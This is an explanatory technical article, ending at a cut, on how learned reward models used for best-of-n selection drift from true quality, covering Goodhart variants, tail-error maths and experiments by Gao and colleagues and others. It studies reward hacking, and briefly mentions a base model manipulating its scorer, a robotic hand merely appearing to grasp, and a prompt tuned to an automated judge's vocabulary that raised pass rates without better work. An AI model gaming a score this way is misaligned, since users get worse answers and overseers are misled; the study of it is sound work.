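# How learned reward models drift from what users want when they are used to select outputs

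## Choosing among outputs with a learned score

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it gives a different answer each time it runs on the same question, and some answers are better than others. A system can use this variation by drawing several answers and keeping one. Suppose a user asks how long a broken wrist takes to heal. The system draws sixteen answers from the language model, called the base model here. A second model, the reward model, takes the question with each answer and outputs a numerical score. The system shows the user the answer with the highest score and discards the other fifteen. This process does not change the base model.

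The user wants an answer with high true quality, meaning one that is accurate, clear and fit for the purpose. The system cannot observe true quality when it chooses, so it relies on the score. When the highest-scoring answer is not the best one, the user gets a worse answer. Comparing more answers also raises the chance that one of them scores far higher than its true quality warrants.

### Where the score comes from

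A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took models of the GPT-3 family and added a component that outputs a single number in place of the next word. The training data are pairwise choices: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers:

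P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the choices people made become as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five to every score would change nothing. Because both answers in a comparison share a prompt, the zero point can also differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3.1 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

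The score is also an estimate from limited evidence. People disagree, the number of comparisons is finite, and the reward model learns whatever features of the text correlate with people's choices, relevant or not. Those choices are also not the same as true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those labellers perfectly would reproduce their mistake.

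### Best-of-n and its uses

The wrist example uses best-of-n sampling with n equal to 16. Older papers also call this method rejection sampling or reranking. For each prompt, the system draws n candidates independently from the base model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. With n equal to 1, it returns an ordinary output. The compute required grows roughly in proportion to n, since every candidate must be generated in full.

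The method is simple, but it competes with more complex ones. OpenAI tested it on WebGPT, a GPT-3 model that answered questions by browsing the web. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that the best of 64 candidates beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to raise its scores. OpenAI suggests that part of the advantage may have come from the 64 attempts visiting many more websites. Even choosing the best of just 4 candidates gave a clear gain in human preference.

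*Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes experiments in which Anthropic researchers sampled many independent chains of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used a learned scoring model to choose among them. With computation equivalent to 256 samples, the model reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and its score kept improving past the point where a majority vote among the answers levelled off. Anthropic said the method was not available in its deployed model.

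Anthropic described a three-step version for code when it announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It sampled several attempts at each problem, discarded patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, this raised Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the same procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.2% to 82.0%. Because the tests and the scoring model were used together, the share of these gains due to the scoring model alone is unknown.

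Other laboratories have put parallel attempts into products and described them in broader terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists a ChatGPT setting that uses "parallel test time compute", and OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 with such a setting. OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately in some cases because it judged that the setting could materially change the risks. It is unclear from the phrase "parallel test time compute" alone whether a reward model, a vote or a further pass by the same model chooses the output. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a system that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them, which differs from picking one by score. Even picking one does not require a separate reward model. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own candidates and found sustained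 gains from drawing more of them.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In best-of-n, the regularity is that higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and the pressure comes from always choosing the output with the top score.

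*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by the single adage. Answer length can illustrate each of them.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the score. If the score equals true quality plus a random error, a very high score is likely to reflect both high quality and a large error in the answer's favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. Longer answers tend to cover more, so a reward model may give some credit for length. The highest-scoring of sixteen candidates will then often be somewhat longer than its content warrants. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to this effect.

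Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those for which the score tracked quality. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the labellers' comparisons, but all the answers were fairly short. The reward model may extend the pattern without limit and score a rambling answer of two thousand words above a good one of three hundred. Gao and colleagues give a similar example and report seeing trained models produce very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. The learned pattern may be too simple to hold outside the observed range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* calls the extremal form harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply where the old pattern stops holding.

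Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. For example, length and quality may be correlated because both depend on how much relevant information an answer contains. If an operator notices that long answers score well and adds an instruction to write at length, the answers will get longer without becoming more informative. Choosing from an existing pool doesn't change the causes, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme it can produce only regressional and extremal effects. Gao and colleagues use the causal label more loosely, for a reward model that has learned length as a feature and so favours longer answers that are no better. They expect the result to look much like regressional error. The difference between the two definitions matters little for plain best-of-n, but it starts to matter when someone edits the prompt in response to the scores.

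Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. For example, a contractor might supply the base model and be paid according to the average score of its outputs. The contractor then has an incentive to train the model to be long-winded, whatever users want. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The base model might also manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

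### Shortfall and downturn

Whatever the mechanism, selection can make the score and true quality diverge. Drift here means that divergence, and it has two grades. In a shortfall, true quality rises with n, but by less than the score does. In a downturn, true quality falls as n grows while the score keeps rising. Researchers often call a downturn overoptimization or reward hacking, though some use "reward hacking" for any exploitation of a faulty score, including cases where quality stays the same.

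A small numerical example by Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, contains both grades. A base model has just five possible outputs. The commonest is worthless. Another, with a probability of 16%, has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. Two rare outputs have still higher scores and are much worse: one has a probability of 3.5% and a quality of 0.4, the other a probability of 0.5%, a quality of 0.1 and the highest score of all. Wahi's figures determine the averages exactly for any n:

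| n | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of returning the overrated output with quality 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

As the number of candidates increases to eight, the score gains 0.48 but true quality gains only 0.37. Beyond eight, true quality falls, and by 64 nearly all the benefit of selection has gone. The number of candidates at which average true quality is highest, the peak n, is 8 in this case. An operator who saw only the scores would see steady improvement.

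Some shortfall is almost inevitable, because an imperfect score is enough to cause it. The exceptions are errors that don't change the order of the candidates. As Wahi notes, if every score is too high by the same amount, best-of-n chooses the same output it would have chosen by true quality.

Gao and colleagues show that when quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, expected true quality rises whenever the score rises, so noise of that sort cannot by itself cause a downturn. They did observe true quality falling, which they attributed mostly to extremal effects. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The strong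 law corresponds closely to a downturn, while the weak law describes something worse than a shortfall, because in a shortfall extra candidates still bring some gain.

The two grades also require different evidence. Scores have no natural zero or unit, so showing that quality rose less than the score requires putting both on a common scale, as Gao and colleagues did by recentring and rescaling their reward models. A downturn can be shown without this conversion, by observing that quality falls as n increases.

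### Selection compared with training on the same score

An operator who trusts a reward model can use it to choose among outputs or to train the base model. Wahi compares these two options with each other and with repeatedly revising the prompt. The comparison uses mathematical argument and published results, with no new experiments on language models.

Best-of-n can only return an output that the base model produced unaided. If all sixteen answers about the wrist are wrong, no score can give the user a correct one. For the same reason, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, treats gains from parallel sampling as a sign of unused ability. It argues that if such sampling helps, the model could already reach at least one correct path, and better verification could pick it out more often.

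The same cap applies to harm, because the system can return a bad output with an inflated score only if that output is in the pool. If the output has probability p on each draw, its chance of appearing at least once among n candidates is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an output that appears once in a thousand draws on average, that chance is 1.6% with sixteen candidates and 63% with a thousand. Training can raise p itself, after which the output may become common on later prompts even without selection.

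This protection depends on how rare an output is relative to n, since, as Wahi points out, a language model ordinarily gives every permitted sequence of words some probability above zero. But an error that seldom appears in ordinary sampling will also seldom appear in the data the operator uses to check the reward model, so the check may miss an error that a large n would expose.

A small n doesn't help either when the overrated output is common. Wahi's example includes a second set of scores, in which the worthless output that the base model produces half the time scores highest. Average true quality then drops from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four, so it is best not to select by that score at all.

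OpenAI describes best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimization. It measures optimization by KL divergence, which is how far, in nats, the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from that of the base model. For best-of-n this is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for sixteen candidates. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically train with reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n both raises true quality and begins to lower it at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, so 60,000 candidates is not a safe limit. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

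The clearest advantage of selection is that an operator can reverse it. Setting n back to 1 restores the base model's ordinary behaviour at once, whereas undoing training requires an earlier copy of the weights. This holds only while the selected outputs are not used for anything else. If a developer uses them as training data, a practice known as distillation, the behaviour that selection favoured can persist in the weights after selection has stopped. A prompt can also preserve a fault. Wahi describes a production case in which a revised prompt adopted the preferred vocabulary of an automated judge. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. With a prompt like that in place, lowering n changes how the system chooses among the candidates, but all of them still use the judge's preferred vocabulary.

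## Why picking the highest score also picks the errors

In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. Even if the bidders are right on average, the winner is likely to have overestimated the item's value and to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. A reward model can be right on average about all sixteen answers in the wrist example and still overrate the one with the top score. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

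### A shortfall without a downturn

The simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose the true quality of the base model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is true quality plus an error that has the same distribution and is independent of quality.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.50. Quality and error affect the score in the same way, so the winner has an expected true quality of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25, while a randomly chosen candidate has an expected error of zero. Choosing by true quality would have given an expected quality of 1.77.

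With 100 candidates, the expected score rises to 3.55 and the expected quality to 1.77, so selecting with this reward model takes about 100 candidates to match the quality a perfect judge would get from 16. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Expected quality keeps rising however many candidates are added, as Gao and colleagues showed for errors of this kind, but only half as fast as the score.

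The shortfall depends on how large the errors are. On average, quality accounts for a share of the winning score equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the errors had half the standard deviation of quality, that share would be 80%, and the winner of sixteen would have an expected quality of 1.58. An operator who knew the share could multiply every score by it to get a forecast of quality that is right on average, but the same answer would still win.

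### From scores to ranks

In the Gaussian case, expected quality rises linearly with score, however high the score. With real reward models, this relationship may not hold at the top of the range. Replacing scores with ranks helps show what happens when it doesn't.

Let an answer's rank u be the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. If a higher score always meant a better answer on average, Q would rise all the way from u = 0 to u = 1.

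A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any rank. For the winner of n draws to have rank u, one of the n candidates must land there and each of the other n − 1 must rank below it, which happens with probability u for each. The winner's rank therefore has the probability density n u^(n−1), provided there are no ties. Averaging Q over that density gives V(n), the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns:

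V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The formula also holds for an average over many prompts if Q is averaged in the same way. Khalaf and colleagues use this representation, and in *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their account of downturns on it.

Only the order of the scores affects which answer wins. Adding candidates only moves the winner's likely position up the curve. With n candidates, the winner's average rank is n/(n + 1), which is 0.50 for one candidate, 0.94 for sixteen and 0.98 for 64. With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the 1% of the base model's answers that the reward model scores highest. Its scores for the other 99% then matter mostly for keeping those answers from being selected.

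A small flaw at the top of a reward model's ranking can do a lot of damage. Suppose the model ranks answers perfectly up to the 99th percentile, with Q(u) = u, but the top 1% are all worthless, with Q(u) = 0. The formula then gives V(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1).

| n | Average true quality | Without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
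| 64 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

Average quality peaks at 0.81, with nine and ten candidates tied. The tenth candidate has a 1% chance of landing in the worthless top percentile. If none of the first nine has landed there, it displaces an answer worth about 0.89, which lowers average quality by 0.008. This loss cancels the average gain of 0.008 from the chance that the tenth candidate is better than the first nine. The eleventh candidate brings the same average loss but a smaller gain, because the best answer so far is already better.

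This reward model would do very well in an ordinary test. It scores the better of two answers higher about 98% of the time (its rank accuracy), because it goes wrong only when one of the two comes from the top percentile. Yet picking its highest-scoring answer from 100 candidates gives a worse result than picking at random. The reward model in the Gaussian case has a rank accuracy of only 75%, but adding candidates there never makes the selected answer worse.

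### Errors that are independent of quality

Whether Q turns downward at the highest scores depends on what kind of answer receives them. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where true quality has a maximum and errors are, as before, independent of quality. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they find that the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the base model's answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. An answer that scores 6 is either a good answer with an error of 5 or a bad answer with an error of 6. The smaller error is more probable, but how much more depends on how the errors are distributed.

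With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5. This ratio keeps growing at higher scores, so an extreme score is overwhelming evidence of a good answer. Under a Laplace distribution, each additional unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, about 2.7 if the scale is 1, so a score of 20 is no better evidence than a score of 2. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors remain fairly common. With Student's t with three degrees of freedom, for example, an error of 100 is only 4% rarer than an error of 99. A score that high gives almost no information about quality, and the answer is about as likely to be good as any other answer from the base model.

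The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is good, under each distribution.

| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 | Score 20 | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 97% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | Rises to a plateau |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 66% | 55% | Peaks, then returns to the base average |

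In the heavy-tailed case, Gui and colleagues calculate that true quality peaks at 11 candidates, even if the errors are three times as large. With one degree of freedom, which makes extreme errors even more common, the peak is at 5 candidates, and with five degrees it is at 22 to 24. Larger errors of the same type mainly reduce the gain from selection at the peak.

In all of these cases, the quality of the selected output stays at or above the base average. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can cancel the benefit of selection, but at very large n the system is then in effect choosing at random, which gives average quality equal to the base.

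With Gaussian errors, the reward model in this example still returns a bad answer about 7 or 8% of the time when it picks from 64 candidates. A perfect judge would almost never do so, because at least one of the 64 would almost certainly be good. Gui and colleagues prove that the reward model's failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of n, the number of candidates, so each further reduction needs many more candidates than the last.

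They also simulated selection from up to 512 candidates, with nine types of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality. Neither Gaussian nor Laplace errors ever produced a downturn in quality, but Student's t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced one at every level of correlation. For the heaviest tail they tried, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the number of candidates at which quality peaked from 12 to 32 and cut the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a quality scale about 3.5 units wide. A better reward model with the same type of error delayed the downturn but did not prevent it.

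*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that penalizing KL divergence during training does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Similarly, in selection, a small n automatically limits KL divergence, to about 1.5 nats for 11 candidates, but in the example above true quality falls with more than 11. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety unless we also know something about the errors.

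### Correct answers against incorrect ones

The reassuring result for Gaussian errors depends on the strong assumption that the errors are independent of answer quality. A reward model may score bad answers less consistently than good ones. For example, correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones can range from obvious nonsense to a polished argument with one false step.

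In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) model problems on which every candidate is either correct or incorrect, and give each group its own distribution of scores. Best-of-n succeeds when the top-scoring correct candidate outscores every incorrect one. Both groups' highest scores rise as n grows, so success at large n depends on which rises faster.

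For a normal distribution, the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. A higher mean is a fixed advantage, whereas the effect of a larger standard deviation grows with n. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, selection helps at first and does harm later. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of candidates at which the incorrect side catches up:

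n* = exp( (difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of standard deviations)²) )

When the means are one point apart, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The exponential makes n* very sensitive to small measurement errors. Measuring that last difference as 0.30 instead of 0.25 would lower n* to about 260.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact optimum. The approximation for the maxima is rough when n is small, and the formula doesn't account for how many of the candidates are correct. Suppose half the base model's answers are correct, and that correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives an n* of 7, but direct calculation shows that the success rate peaks at about 65% with about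 five candidates. By 64 candidates, it has fallen to around 50%, the same as for a single draw. Yano and colleagues also turn n* into a rule for stopping early, which requires estimates of the means and standard deviations.

Gui and colleagues find Gaussian errors harmless, while Yano and colleagues find that they can be ruinous. The results differ because only Gui and colleagues assume that errors are independent of quality. Under that assumption, the scores of correct and incorrect answers have the same standard deviation. As more answers are sampled, the highest scores in the two groups rise at the same rate, so the group with the higher mean keeps its lead. In the formula, the difference of standard deviations is zero and n* goes to infinity.

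Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proving that if errors are Gaussian and their spread varies with quality, the selected answers come increasingly from the quality level with the widest spread as n grows. This happens because, at high enough scores, a difference in spread outweighs any difference in means. In the example just given, a score of 6 is five standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only four above the mean for incorrect ones, so an answer with that score is about 60 times as likely to be incorrect as correct.

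If the worst answers have the most erratic scores, true quality falls towards the worst level the base model produces, whereas heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality only return it to the base average. Gui and colleagues simulated the case where the worst answers have the most erratic scores, using six levels of correlation between score and quality. In four of them, true quality peaked at between 4 and 32 candidates and then fell, in the worst case to below the level of random selection. The reward model still had a rank accuracy of about 83% in one of these four cases. Erratic scores are a problem only when bad answers benefit from them. When Gui and colleagues gave the best answers the most erratic scores instead, true quality was highest at the largest n they tried in all six cases.

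Yano and colleagues applied six openly available reward models to existing sets of 10,000 answers each, covering mathematics, formal proof and programming problems. Correct answers had a higher average score in most settings, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This suggests that the conditions for a downturn are common. It gives little indication of when the downturn would begin, since a slight difference in spread can delay it until there are thousands of candidates.

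If the highest-scoring few per cent of candidates are correct answers, best-of-n can keep improving however heavy the upper tail of the scores is. The score distribution alone doesn't show whether those candidates are correct, so a heavy tail is not in itself a warning sign.

### When the curve has a single peak

In every case so far, true quality has changed direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a general theorem for best-of-n, covering any true quality that stays within fixed limits. A counterexample shows that the claim is too broad. Suppose answers have a true quality of 1 if they rank between the median and the 90th percentile or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Average true quality rises from 0.40 with one candidate to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.05 with 45, and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000.

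Gui and colleagues prove a narrower result: V(n) can have fewer turning points than Q(u), but not more. If quality never falls as rank rises, extra candidates never lower the average quality of the selected output. If quality rises with rank and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak, so once adding a candidate stops helping, adding more won't help either.

The condition can fail, for example, when easy and hard prompts are mixed. Quality may have a single peak for each group but at different ranks, so the average over all prompts can have several peaks. An operator who sees quality dip in such a mixture can't be sure that it will keep falling.

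In the contest between normally distributed scores, Q turns at most once, so its curve can take only four shapes. Two comparisons are enough to identify which one.

| True quality as n grows | Higher average score | Larger spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Improves throughout | Correct answers | Correct answers, or equal |
| Rises, then falls | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
| Falls, then rises | Incorrect answers | Correct answers |
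| Declines throughout | Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers, or equal |

The average scores of correct and incorrect answers determine whether going from one candidate to two helps. It helps exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one in more than half of all such pairs. When the number of candidates, n, is large, the result depends on the spreads of the two sets of scores, or on the averages if the spreads are equal.

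Khalaf and colleagues call the second shape reward hacking and the third reward grokking, after a term for delayed learning. If the curve has the third shape, an operator who tests only four candidates could reject a reward model that would have worked well with a thousand. This shape is probably uncommon. In one tally by Yano and colleagues, incorrect answers had the higher average score in only 11% of problem instances, and that figure includes cases where quality declines throughout. When the curve has a single peak, a simple search can find the best n, and HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, relies on this.

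### Why a rising curve proves nothing about larger n

An operator can estimate Q from a pool of candidates with known quality and use it to compute V(n) for n up to the size of the pool. Even if V(n) is still rising at that point, it may not keep rising for larger n.

Gui and colleagues prove that no such curve can justify the assumption. For any curve measured up to some number of candidates, another matches it arbitrarily closely over that range but later falls back to the base average. This can happen when a flaw is confined to a small fraction δ of answers, all top-ranked. Such a flaw can change V(n) by at most nδ times the range of quality, so it has little effect while n is far below 1/δ. It dominates once n is far above 1/δ, because selection then reaches the flawed answers.

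Suppose again that a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that those in the top 0.01% are worthless. With 100 candidates, the selected answer's average true quality is 0.98, compared with 0.99 without the flaw. With 10,000 candidates, it is 0.37. A test on 500 prompts with 100 candidates each would contain about five worthless answers among 50,000. They would lower average quality by 0.01, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

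In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true quality was still rising at 512 candidates when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost Gaussian. In theory, it still eventually falls back to the base average. Rare faults can have the same effect. If a reward model's errors are Gaussian except for an occasional one from a heavy-tailed distribution, true quality is still certain to return to the base average. Making these heavy-tailed errors half as common roughly doubles the number of candidates an operator can compare before their effect shows.

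How quickly bad answers become rarer as scores rise can support a guess about larger n, but only if the trend continues at higher scores than those observed. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates sampled. An operator who has tested selection with 64 candidates and wants to use 1,000 therefore needs a new test with at least 1,000 candidates per prompt.

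## How much quality is lost as more candidates are compared

In theory, selection can lose a little of its benefit or leave the user worse off than a random answer would, so the size of the loss has to be measured experimentally. This requires judgements of the true quality of thousands of candidates, which are expensive to collect from people. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

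### A reward model as the judge

The judge, or gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. A base model of 1.2 billion parameters then generated candidates, a small reward model picked the winner, and the winner's gold score counted as its true quality.

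The gold score first rose with n and later fell. A formula with two coefficients, a and b, described the whole course:

R(d) = d (a − b d)

Here R is the winner's average gold score, with the base model's average set to zero and the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base model's outputs. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula when they had results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and they report that the formula accurately predicted the results beyond 1,000.

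The divergence itself needs no measurement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the formula, which follows from the distribution of the winner's rank. Answers from the base model fall evenly over the ranks, while the winner's rank u has density n u^(n−1). The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over winners. Since log u averages −1/n for winners, the result is

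KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 3.2 nats for 64 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues treat it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is in general an upper bound. It overstates the divergence when the base model can produce the same output more than once, because copies of one output occupy many ranks. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, the true divergence is about 5.2 nats at 1,000 candidates and cannot exceed 5.3 for any n. The difference is small for long answers, which seldom repeat word for word.

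### Where the curve turns

The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where it reaches a²/(4b). The table uses invented coefficients, with a equal to 1 in both cases.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Quality, b = 0.25 | Quality, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
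| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With b = 0.25, the curve peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes n = 147 candidates. The curve is very flat near the peak, so 16 candidates already bring 90% of the possible gain, and going on to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. Doubling b halves both the height of the peak and the distance to it, but cuts the peak n from 147 to 6, because n grows roughly exponentially with the square of d. An operator who knows a and b only approximately can therefore predict the best achievable quality fairly well, but can hardly predict the best n.

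The score also rises roughly in proportion to d, but faster than true quality does. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two initial slopes as the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the b term as mostly the extremal form. A straight line in d did not fit the score well, and they found no satisfactory formula for it, so the curve predicts true quality better than it predicts the score an operator would see.

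### Larger judges, more comparisons, larger base models

Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller b and a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict a reward model's peak gold score from its size, at least within this family of models and this kind of data.

More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, while training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and training on 8,000 gave 0.655. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684 and did not change the gold scores of the selected answers, so the reward models needed new examples rather than longer training. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to beat chance, though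 Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust when used to select answers, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

The size of the base model had little effect on drift. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion because its unselected answers were already better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between score and quality was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, but if the result holds more widely, a stronger base model neither reduces nor increases drift.

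### When the judge is wrong as well

One prompt from these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from ten candidates, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it chose a muddled answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but the gold model scored far lower (−0.34). From 30,000 candidates, it chose an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water through. That answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

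The example shows that results for a single prompt can be uneven even when the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. It also shows the limits of the judge, since most people would call the sponge the right answer. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the further gap between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models may resemble one another. A gold model from the same family as the models under test may make the same errors, so an answer that both wrongly score highly would count as good, and the measured loss of quality would be too small.

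### Early results with human judges

Some of the first measurements used human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries of Reddit posts from as many as 2,048 candidates and asked labellers to compare the selected summaries with ones people had written. They tried selecting with three learned reward models and with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. With ROUGE, quality peaked at fewer candidates than with any of the reward models, and labellers preferred the summaries at that peak much less often. Quality also fell much faster after the peak.

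The agreement between ROUGE and the labellers helps explain this. ROUGE scored the labellers' preferred summary higher about 57% of the time when both summaries came from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from a model already trained on human feedback. A measure that distinguishes poor summaries from fair ones may be useless for comparing good ones, and when n is large, most of the summaries left to choose from are good.

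In the same work, quality fell most steeply when the reward model was used for training rather than selection. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models hard on an early reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. But when training and selection reached the same average score, the labellers rated the outputs about equally. This suggests that the harm depends more on how high the score is than on the method used to raise it, and selection raises it slowly.

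In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and used it to choose among 64 answers from their browsing model. People preferred the selected answers to unselected ones from the same model 68% of the time, to answers written by the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Selecting among 64 candidates clearly helped, but testing only one number of candidates can't show whether 30 would have done as well.

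Mathematics offered a more exact test, because a solution is either right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) used a learned verifier to choose among solutions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as an early case where comparing more candidates first improved results and then made them worse. By the end of 2022, such downturns had appeared with human judges, exact marking and simulated judges. The reward models in all of these studies are several generations old.

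### How often recent reward models fail

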